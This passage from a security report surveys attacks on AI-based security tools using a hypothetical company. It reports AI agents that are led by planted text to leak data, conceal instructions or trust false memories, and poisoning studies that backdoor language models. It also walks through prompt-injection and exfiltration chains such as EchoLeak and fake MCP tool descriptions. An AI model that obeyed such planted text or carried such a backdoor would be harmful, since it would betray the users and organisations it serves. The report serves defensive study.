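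min<sub>*θ*</sub> E [ max<sub>*x′* ∈ Δ(*x*)</sub> *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x′*), *y*) ]

The inner part takes a file *x* with the correct label *y* and finds the permitted modification *x′* in Δ(*x*) that gives the model *f* the largest error *L*. The outer part adjusts the model to make that largest error as small as possible on average.

McFadden and colleagues gave their seven Android detectors 15 rounds of this training. They then attacked the detectors with two methods that had full access to the model, which is the hardest test. REPLICANT's success rate fell to 9.9%, and an older attack's rate fell to 16.3%. Training against the older attack gave weaker protection, with REPLICANT still succeeding 62.4% of the time.

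The hardened detectors were somewhat worse at ordinary malware detection. In the first month after training, hardening lowered the average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The drop varied widely between designs. One model fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while another had no measurable loss.

A lower F1 can mean more missed malware, more false alarms or both. For a team that already leaves many alerts uninvestigated, extra false alarms may do more harm than the rare attacker who tailors malware to the classifier.

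The protection also covers only the kinds of change the developer thought of. In another test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half of the available pieces of harmless code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. Attackers can gather new code from any app store, so the developer has to keep retraining the detectors.

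Ordinary updates can also undo the hardening. Malware changes quickly, and detectors left without updates for three years averaged an F1 of 26.7. Updating them each month with 400 newly labelled apps raised the average to 49.8. But when the researchers gave hardened detectors the same updates, a full-access attack that had almost never worked began to succeed 19.4% of the time. Adding fresh evasions to every monthly update kept the attack's success rate at 0.6% and F1 at 49.0.

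The protection in that last result seems to have almost no drawbacks, but it was tested against an attacker who kept the same strategy for all three years. An attacker who practised again after each update would probably do better.

### Pages that the visitor and the model read differently

Some newer phishing filters use a language model instead of a trained classifier. The model receives a web page's address, source code and screenshot, and judges whether the page is designed to steal passwords. It can recognize a new scam by identifying the page's purpose, but the attacker controls all three inputs.

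Suppose a criminal copies Marlbeck's login page and writes in the copy's source code that the page is part of the company's security training. The browser doesn't display this text, so an employee sees an ordinary login form. The model's input includes the text, so the model may classify the page as harmless.

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) measured how often this works. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and wrote 25 messages to mislead the model. They tried each message in eight locations on each brand's page, including the title, hidden elements and text in nearly the same colour as the background, for a total of 2,000 pages. Without the messages, all four models they tested identified every page as phishing.

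The researchers counted any answer other than a valid phishing verdict as a success for the attacker, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. They also added messages to 25 real phishing sites to make 225 altered pages. They measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-known sites. The table compares a plain prompt with their proposed defence, InjectDefuser.

| Model | Attack success, test pages: plain | With defence | Attack success, real sites: plain | With defence | False alarms: plain | With defence |
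|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The most effective messages were again cover stories, such as claims that the page was for education, research or security training. With the plain prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Other messages damaged the answer rather than changing the verdict, for example by asking for a format that the filter's software could not read. As with malware, treating a missing verdict as a warning would stop those attacks.

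InjectDefuser wraps the page's content in labels that the attacker cannot predict and tells the model to treat everything inside them as evidence. It can also look up the brand's real web addresses and give them to the model for comparison. Finally, it checks that the model's answer has the required format. The attacker can't change the list of addresses, but the list helps only with the brands it covers.

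The defence helped every model, but not equally. GPT-5's failure rate fell to five pages in 2,000, while Llama 4 Maverick still failed on most pages. The defence's more detailed prompt was unreliable on its own. It reduced GPT-5's failure rate to 10.1% but raised Grok 4 Fast's to 76.2%.

Gemma 3's results resemble the trade-off in hardening a classifier. Its failures on real phishing sites fell from 67.1% to 20.4%, but it then rejected about a quarter of the legitimate sites. A company that used it would block many small suppliers and customers. GPT-5's false alarm rate stayed below 2%, so the trade-off may matter less for stronger models. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may resist these messages better.

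Even GPT-5's best result depended on the test. With the defence in place, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.3% of the time on the imitation pages and 8.9% of the time on the real sites. The difference may be due to the different mixtures of messages, to real pages containing far more material for a message to blend into, or both, but the study does not separate these explanations.

Koide and colleagues searched for real phishing sites that used the technique against AI filters and found no clear example. Attackers may have little reason to use it while most filters rely on other methods, or the search may have missed well-hidden cases.

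Planted instructions were much less effective in a test on phishing emails. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of message to 189 emails, for 1,134 trials per model. The attack got past GPT-4o in 1.1% of trials, Grok-3 in 1.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.9%. Most of the added messages were notices in square brackets telling the model to answer "Safe Email", much like the direct orders that failed in log files. Hasan and colleagues also discarded answers they could not interpret, whereas Koide and colleagues counted such answers as successful attacks.

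In a second test with one kind of message and 1,000 emails, the rate for Grok-3 was 12.3%. Ordinary mistakes could explain that whole figure, because Grok-3 had misclassified 12% of emails in an earlier test without any planted text.

Better writing was more effective than planted orders against Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o rewrote the 189 phishing emails in professional business language while keeping the same requests. Claude had caught nearly all of the originals but missed 12.7% of the rewritten versions. The 1,134 trials of planted orders appear to have used the rewritten emails, which would mean that adding an order to call the email safe made Claude more likely to catch it. The polished emails would probably also be more convincing to the people who received them.

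## What can be tampered with before the tool is used?

An attacker evades a detector by changing the file it checks. An attacker who acts earlier can change the detector's training data or the software it runs on, and may then not need to disguise the file. Poisoning means corrupting data that a model learns from or looks up, before anyone uses it.

Marlbeck's triage agent depends on a lot of material that Marlbeck did not write. An outside company trained its language model on text from the web. The agent looks up suspicious domains in a threat intelligence feed, a stream of reports about attackers and the addresses and files they use. It retrieves procedures from a document store and keeps notes on earlier alerts. The table shows what access an attacker needs to poison each kind of material and how a defender could repair the damage.

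| Poisoned material | Access the attacker needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that a language model first trains on | Publishing pages that the developer later collects | Replace or retrain the model |
| Examples that adapt a model to security work | Supplying the examples, or publishing an adapted model | Replace or retrain the model |
| Files that update a malware classifier | Uploading files to a service that the vendor learns from | Remove the files and retrain |
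| Threat intelligence | Publishing a blog post or a report in an open feed | Delete the report and recheck verdicts based on it |
| Documents that an assistant retrieves | Writing to the document store, or to a public source it copies | Delete the document and recheck verdicts based on it |
| An agent's memory | Getting the agent to read planted text once | Delete the false memory and any later notes based on it |

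### A classifier that trusts Alice

Companies often fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that downloads a fine-tuned model because it scored well on a benchmark. The team doesn't know that the model's maker trained it to dismiss every alert from a user called Alice.

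To test the idea, they wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and kept a tenth for validation. For the poisoned models, they added 100 malicious alerts from Alice labeled "benign". They then tested each model on 100 more of Alice's malicious alerts.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Alice's attacks dismissed, Llama | Alice's attacks dismissed, Qwen |
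|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models had a complete blind spot for one user, Alice, and otherwise worked well. The untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% and both poisoned models scored 82.7%, which add up to exactly 100%. But these scores would also result if 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious, the untuned model labeled every alert malicious, and the poisoned models labeled every alert benign. The paper does not report how the poisoned models labeled malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the blind spot was limited to Alice.

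A backdoor that made a model dismiss every alert would be easy to detect, because a team would notice as soon as it tried a few known attacks. But the model would still score well on a benchmark made up mostly of harmless alerts, so a buyer should ask what share of attacks it catches and test it on alerts from the buyer's own users and machines.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one through fine-tuning, or by publishing documents on the web that a developer may later include in the much larger body of text used for a language model's initial training.

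Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write nonsense after the trigger.

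The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

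An intruder could use a backdoor that produces nonsense against a SOC by putting the trigger in a browser description, so that the triage agent would fail to analyse any alert that contained it. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

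In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could then change what the agent does at any time by rewriting the script, without changing the backdoor.

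One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of a target company, which would come from the company's own computers. With the company name as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. With the rare string, it succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

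Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A 92.7% rate on that measure could mean an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that handles thousands of alerts.

The rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the rate in the largest model was only 3.2%. The 92.7% rate came from documents that presented the command as an ordinary fact, for instance in a note about routine maintenance. These documents are also harder to filter out because they have no conversation format to search for.

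The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over a security agent. In Hu and colleagues' test, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still triggered the command on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test the company-name trigger with so few documents. Success rose with model size, and commercial models are far larger than the ones they could afford to train. Only the developers can inspect the training text of most commercial models, so a company's practical protection is to limit which commands its agent can run.

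### Poisoning the warning that a classifier is out of date

Classifiers become less accurate as malware changes, so some systems add a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike those in the classifier's training data. Analysts examine the most unusual files, and the vendor uses them to retrain the classifier. Malware then has to evade both models, because the drift detector can send analysts a file that the classifier labels harmless.

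In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on this combination. One of their two drift detectors, CADE, turns each file into a point in space and finds the centre of the harmless files and the centre of the malicious ones. For each class *i*, it calculates

*A<sub>i</sub>* = |*d<sub>i</sub>* − *m<sub>i</sub>*| / (*b* × *m<sub>i</sub>*)

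Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the file's distance from the centre of the class, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the median distance for training files in that class, and *b* is a constant. The drift score is the smaller of the two values, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class. In most tests, the analysts examined the 500 files with the highest scores, about 8% of the new Windows files or 12% of the new Android ones.

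The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and built substitute models from it. For Windows files, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the program. When each change could cover up to a quarter of a feature's range, 77.7% of the malware got past the classifier, and when it could cover up to three quarters, all of the malware did.

Against the classifier and CADE together, larger changes to the malware eventually made the attack less successful, because they moved it so far from the files the classifier labels malicious that it no longer resembled harmless files either. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the two classes. A large change could improve the attack against Transcendent, because a file deep on the harmless side looks typical even if it resembles no other file.

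The researchers then tried poisoning. The attacker makes the same changes to harmless programs and uploads them to a file-sharing service where the vendor collects new training data. An analyst correctly labels the programs harmless, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. After retraining, the classifier should treat the changes as a sign of harmless software.

Poisoning gave the attacker limited additional benefit. With the smallest changes, 1,000 poisoned Windows files raised the success rate against the classifier alone from 77.7% to 85.5%. When the attacker used a different kind of substitute model, poisoning lowered the rate from 78.5% to 73.7%. With the largest changes, evasion alone could already fool the classifier every time, so poisoning could not raise the rate further.

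Adding more poisoned files could even help the defender. CADE's model has to keep different files distinguishable, and there is limited room near the harmless centre. When poisoned files crowded that area, the model moved files with the attacker's changes further out, where they looked unusual. In one small version of CADE, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from the centre from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger version showed no increase on the same data.

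These tests gave the attacker a large advantage because every file the vendor added in retraining was poisoned. A real attacker's files would be mixed with thousands of genuine new ones. The results suggest that adding more poison or making bigger changes is not enough, and that the attacker has to know which drift detector the vendor uses.

### False reports about real threats

Threat intelligence is easier to poison than a training set, because anyone can publish a report and a tool may use it the same day. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sets up a domain for a future malware campaign. Before using it, the attacker publishes a blog post under the name of an invented security company. According to the post, an investigation found that the domain delivers updates for a browser extension, and readers should suppress alerts about the domain.

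The researchers added this post to a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news, then queried a language model about the domain. The model's output described the domain as benign and cited the post's findings. No other document mentioned the domain, so nothing in the collection contradicted the attacker's account. The technique resembles the cover stories that intruders can plant in logs, but it doesn't require access to the target's systems.

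Jia and colleagues' defence scores each document by how much support it gets from others, using PageRank, the method with which Google ranked web pages:

*α*(*i*) = (1 − *β*)/*n* + *β* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*w<sub>ji</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>jk</sub>*) *α*(*j*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of documents, *w<sub>ji</sub>* measures how strongly document *j* builds on document *i*, and *β* is 0.85. A document that nothing else builds on gets only the small first term. The full score also favours recent documents and those by authors whose earlier work scored well. With these scores, the model replied that it did not know whether the domain was dangerous. In five further tests, each with ten false passages about a known hacking group, it answered correctly four times and declined to answer once.

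Under the same formula, a genuine first report of a new attack would score as badly as the fake, because it also has no other documents supporting it. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they describe their six cases on threat intelligence as illustrative. They also assumed that the attacker would not try to raise the fake's score, for example by publishing several reports that support each other.

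False threat reports can also mislead people. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers, whatever their background, could not tell machine-written threat intelligence from the real thing. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar blog might at least check whether the company behind it exists.

### When an agent can check a claim

Before answering a question, many AI security tools search a store of text for the closest passages and put them in the model's context. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that security teams use to test their own systems by looking for ways to exploit software flaws. They added false write-ups to the agents' document store, which held 8,651 technical write-ups. Each false one took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

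A typical false write-up acknowledged the real flaw, explained why it supposedly could not be exploited, and sometimes suggested a different approach that would fail. The write-ups contained no instructions to the model. An agent that believed one would report a vulnerable system as safe or waste effort elsewhere.

Park, Choi and Nam tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real software flaws. The agent rejected the claims about three famous older flaws, including Log4Shell, which it knew well from training. The other eight flaws were disclosed after its training data ended, and it accepted the false claims about seven of them. It rejected the eighth claim because it knew enough about the affected program, Redis, although an earlier model had accepted that claim.

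They explain the pattern by what evidence an agent can use against a claim:

- If the code in front of it contradicts the claim, the agent rejects it.
- If the code does not settle the question, the result depends on what the model learned in training, so newer models do better.
- If the answer depends on how an outside component behaves when it runs, and the model has no knowledge of that component, the agent accepts the claim.

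This account is sensible, but the results are not an independent test of it, because the researchers sorted the real flaws into these categories partly by whether the agent had accepted the false claims. Assigning the categories before running the agent would be a stronger test.

Telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it could not reduced acceptance from 100% to about zero in five hacking exercises where it could consult source code instead. Retrieving several documents also helped when a correct one existed. In the first days after a new flaw becomes public, there may be no source code or correct document available, yet this is when Marlbeck would most want its assistant to identify which servers need urgent repair. Park and colleagues recommend that a person review any plan that rests on a claim the agent cannot verify.

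### A note that outlasts the alert

Some agents keep notes on what they learn for use in later work. An attacker can poison these notes without special access, because planted text may end up in them after the agent reads it just once.

Suppose an intruder uses the browser description to claim that a range of addresses belongs to Marlbeck's security-testing contractor. The triage agent closes the alert and records that traffic from this range is approved. A month later, the intruder attacks from the same range without planting any text. A filter that inspects the new logs would find nothing suspicious, because the false statement now comes from the agent's own memory.

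In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's memory after each session as depending on its previous memory and everything that happened in the session, including text from outsiders. They planted one piece of text in one tool result and followed its effects through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. The false note could also spread, because an agent that acted on it might record the action as a new memory, which would remain even if someone deleted the original note.

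Storing a false memory seems to be easier than getting it to affect an agent's behaviour. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attack stored its chosen memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that attempts to store a memory succeeded 98% of the time on average across its agents, and that the memories affected behaviour about 60% of the time. The two memory designs with lower storage rates rewrite what they read before saving it, which sometimes removes the attacker's text.

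Whether a false memory does harm depends heavily on what the agent does next. In tests of agent actions, *Hidden in Memory* found that agents retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time for tasks related to it, but only 13% to 18% of the time for unrelated ones. The whole attack, from planting the memory to harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A false memory may rarely matter in a general assistant that moves between many subjects, but a triage agent judges similar alerts all day, so its work would be much closer to the related tasks.

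*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned text did more damage when it arrived through tools or other agents than when it came from the user. This matters for triage agents because nearly everything they read arrives through tools.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An attacker can also corrupt the software around the model without changing the model or its data. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Programs that use it tend to hold access keys for several providers.

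At 10:52 UTC on 24 March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is a first-hand account by the company that first reported the malicious version to PyPI. At FutureSearch, an MCP plugin running inside the coding tool Cursor depended on LiteLLM and downloaded that version without the engineers choosing to install it.

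The package contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. As Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, points out, installing the package was therefore enough to trigger the theft. In version 1.82.7, which was also malicious, a program had to load the library first. The malware worked in three steps:

1. It collected passwords, cloud credentials, private keys for remote logins, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files in which developers often keep access keys.
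2. It encrypted the collection and sent it to a domain with a name similar to LiteLLM's.
3. It installed a lasting backdoor. On Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, it also tried to read every stored secret and to install the backdoor on each machine.

A bug in the malware made it start a new Python process, which ran the malicious file again and started another, until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the crash and used Claude Code to find the cause. PyPI blocked the package within hours, but without the bug the theft might have continued for longer.

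LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they ran when building new versions, according to their statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. They say customers who used the official packaged copy of their server were not affected, because it specifies the exact version of every component and so did not download the new release.

This was an ordinary supply-chain attack. The malware did not deceive a model and would have worked the same way in a charting library. The remedies are also familiar: pinning component versions, delaying the adoption of new releases and replacing every credential on an affected machine. However, the AI tool made the target more valuable. If Marlbeck's triage agent had used the malicious version, the attackers could have obtained its credentials for the SIEM and for the response tool that disables accounts.

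### False MCP servers and settings that restart an attack

SANDWORM_MODE was a set of malicious packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Much of its behaviour was conventional. SecurityWeek reports that it stole credentials and cryptocurrency keys immediately, then searched password managers and spread to other packages. It delayed the more noticeable steps so that a short sandbox test would miss them. It also collected access keys for AI services, which a thief can use at the victim's expense, and planted a fake MCP server on the victim's computer.

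An MCP server offers tools to a language model. When an agent connects, the server sends each tool's name and description, which the agent's software adds to the model's context. An attacker who controls the server can therefore put instructions in a description, and the model may follow them even if it never uses that tool. The attacker also receives whatever the model sends to the server's tools and controls the results they return.

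Suppose someone at Marlbeck connects the triage agent to a free server that looks up the reputation of network addresses. The server's description might tell the agent to include the full text of the alert "to improve accuracy", and the agent would then send the names of Marlbeck's machines and users to an outsider. The server could also report that the attacker's addresses are safe. Its operator could run it normally for months and change the description after Marlbeck had approved it.

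Ordinary malware can plant the server, since this only requires adding an entry to the AI tool's settings. A server that runs on the victim's computer can also read many files directly, without any help from a model. The attack depends on the model's behaviour only when the attacker tries to get the agent to use its other tools. The agent has access to Marlbeck's SIEM, which the server's program may not be able to reach itself.

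Settings files can also make an attack persist. Some AI coding tools can run commands listed in a project's settings whenever the tool opens. If malware adds its own command, that command remains after the malicious package is deleted and restarts the attack the next time a developer opens the project. If the settings are stored with the project's code, colleagues who download the code may get the command too.

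This works without fooling a model, because ordinary software reads the settings and runs the command. The malicious LiteLLM file did the same thing through Python, and SANDWORM_MODE used Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a programmer saves or shares code. A security team that already checks where programs can start automatically needs to add its AI tools' settings to the list. Text planted in a coding agent's written guidance files, by contrast, has no effect until a model reads and follows it, and a scan for unexpected commands may miss it.

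### Packages that did not exist until a model named them

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, usually with names that sound right for the task. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malware under those names. A person or agent that follows the same recommendation then installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular packages.

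Attackers have long published malicious packages and waited for someone to install them. The source of victims is new, because nobody would look for the package if a model had not invented its name. An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model repeats it. A name that the model suggests to many users who ask the same question could bring in victims for as long as the model is in use.

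Suppose Marlbeck's agent, which can write and run scripts, needs to read logs in an unusual format. It writes one that relies on a package with a plausible name, and the installation succeeds because an attacker registered that name a week earlier. Checking that the package exists would not prevent this. Letting the agent install packages only from an approved list would stop the attack.

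## How does confidential data leave through AI tools?

To judge an alert, Marlbeck's triage agent gives a language model the names of the company's machines, its users' login records and whatever else the alert contains. If the model runs on a provider's servers, all of this leaves Marlbeck in the ordinary course of work. Confidential data can reach the wrong people in four ways:

- An employee pastes it into an outside AI service.
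- An assistant shows an employee material that the employee could technically open but was never meant to find.
- An attacker's text makes an assistant send data out.
- The AI provider, or a company between it and the customer, keeps prompts and answers that later become exposed.

### What an intruder could learn from a SOC

An intruder who has just broken into a network usually doesn't know which machines matter, which have known flaws or what the security team is watching. Leaked security data can save the intruder weeks of searching. A list of unpatched systems shows which flaws to exploit on each machine. Alerts show what the detection rules catch, and case notes show whether the team has noticed the break-in.

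Logs can also contain passwords. People sometimes type their password into the username box by mistake, and the system may record it in plain text as the username in a failed login. When they log in correctly from the same machine a few seconds later, the log records their real username. An analyst who pastes both entries into a chatbot to ask what went wrong has disclosed a working username and password.

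A stolen password is useless once the user changes it, but the layout of a network can help an intruder for years. Removing the sensitive parts before the data reaches a model is also hard, because the model often needs those same addresses and machine names to assess an alert.

### The head of a security agency and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US agency that defends federal networks (CISA), uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The uploads set off internal security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Politico revealed the uploads on January 27, 2026.

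According to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, CISA replied that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception, and that the agency blocks the service by default. The exception permitted use of ChatGPT, but someone still had to decide whether each document was appropriate to upload.

The alerts could notify the agency of the uploads but not retrieve the documents. In a February 5 letter, Senator Grassley (2026) asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them. He also mentioned an earlier cyberattack that released "critical information about the operation of U.S. infrastructure".

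Security staff often use AI services without approval. SC UK's *Research* reports on a survey of 500 cybersecurity professionals by the security company Mindgard, in which 86% used AI and 24% admitted using it through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions. Personal accounts fall under the provider's consumer terms, so the employer's agreements on storage and training don't apply. The employer also lacks the administrator access needed to see what the employee entered.

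Unapproved AI use is common outside security teams too. In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. These figures don't show how many entered confidential data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects unapproved use to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organizations can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Thomson Reuters argues that outright bans tend to make such use even harder to see, so a ban may not help much.

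### Files that nobody was meant to find

Companies often give employees access to more files than they intend. Suppose someone at Marlbeck saved a security test report three years ago in a folder that the whole company can open. The report contains an administrator's password. Only the security team knows the report exists, so nobody else has read it.

Marlbeck then gives its staff an assistant that searches every file they are allowed to open. A depot clerk asks how to log in to the parcel system, and the answer quotes the password from the report. The access controls worked as configured, but until then being hard to find had also protected the file. Company search engines already had this problem, but an assistant makes it worse because the clerk doesn't need to search for the file or even recognize it as a security report. An intruder who steals the clerk's account can use the assistant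 in the same way.

In a related failure, a coding error let Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat messages, summarize emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels meant to prevent this, BleepingComputer reported in February 2026. Microsoft detected the error on January 21 and began rolling out a fix in early February. The control failed, but users could already open these emails, so the case doesn't show an employee discovering someone else's secrets. Dated public reports of such discoveries are rare, probably because the material stays inside the company and nobody outside has to be told.

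### EchoLeak, from the email to the outgoing request

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by emailing one employee. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account of the attack:

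1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches for relevant passages and puts them in the model's context, including part of the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
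4. The model gives that address as the location of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses an unusual way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. The browser may load images only from approved sites, so the attacker's address is wrapped in a request to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list.
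6. The Teams service fetches the attacker's address, and the stolen information appears in the attacker's server log.

The attack fails if Copilot doesn't retrieve the email in the second step. Search systems of this kind often turn the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and choose the passages with the highest similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

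A short email on one subject would be similar to only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on many workplace subjects, expecting Copilot to divide it into passages. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

The attacker could not choose the employee's question, so the attacker could steal only what Copilot had in its context at that moment. That could still include the whole conversation, internal files and messages. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that the email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

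Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It published an advisory on June 11 and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the unusual links from incoming outside content, and reportedly lets companies keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Stripping links blocks the route the researchers found for getting data out, but the model can still read a stranger's text alongside internal documents unless a company also restricts outside messages.

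Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack of the same type, which used a Copilot flaw found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

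In a comment on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) names three conditions that make such thefts possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A SOC's agent meets the first two because its job requires them. The third depends on its tools. If Marlbeck's agent can look up suspicious web addresses, an intruder could write text that tells it to check an address on the intruder's server that includes a machine name or password, and the lookup would send that data to the intruder.

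### Ways out that a filter allows

A common safeguard is to let an AI tool contact only approved sites, but an approved site can still pass data to an attacker. In the EchoLeak attack, Teams, an approved service, forwarded the data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar weakness. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent's approved list included Anthropic's own service, where customers can store files. Researchers at PromptArmor planted text containing the access key for an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the victim's files to that account, where the attacker could collect them.

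Another researcher had reported a similar weakness to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it was a model safety issue and outside the scope of its program for security flaws. The researcher objected that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. The distinction matters because the weakness was in ordinary network settings, which a company can fix without changing the model.

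In 2026, the Ghostjacking researchers at Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The app sent outgoing traffic through a gateway that checked a token, a piece of signed data that specified what the app was allowed to do. The attacker took a token with broad permissions from their own copy of Claude Desktop and put it in a document with planted instructions. When the victim asked Claude to analyze the document, the gateway accepted the attacker's token and let the victim's data out, even though network restrictions were on. SC Media reports that Anthropic patched the flaw before Tenet presented it that August.

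The gateway needed to check that the token belonged to that user's own session. Checking the token's signature would not have helped, because the token appears to have been genuine. Omitting the session check is a familiar mistake in software that handles logins, and fixing it does not require a model that resists planted text.

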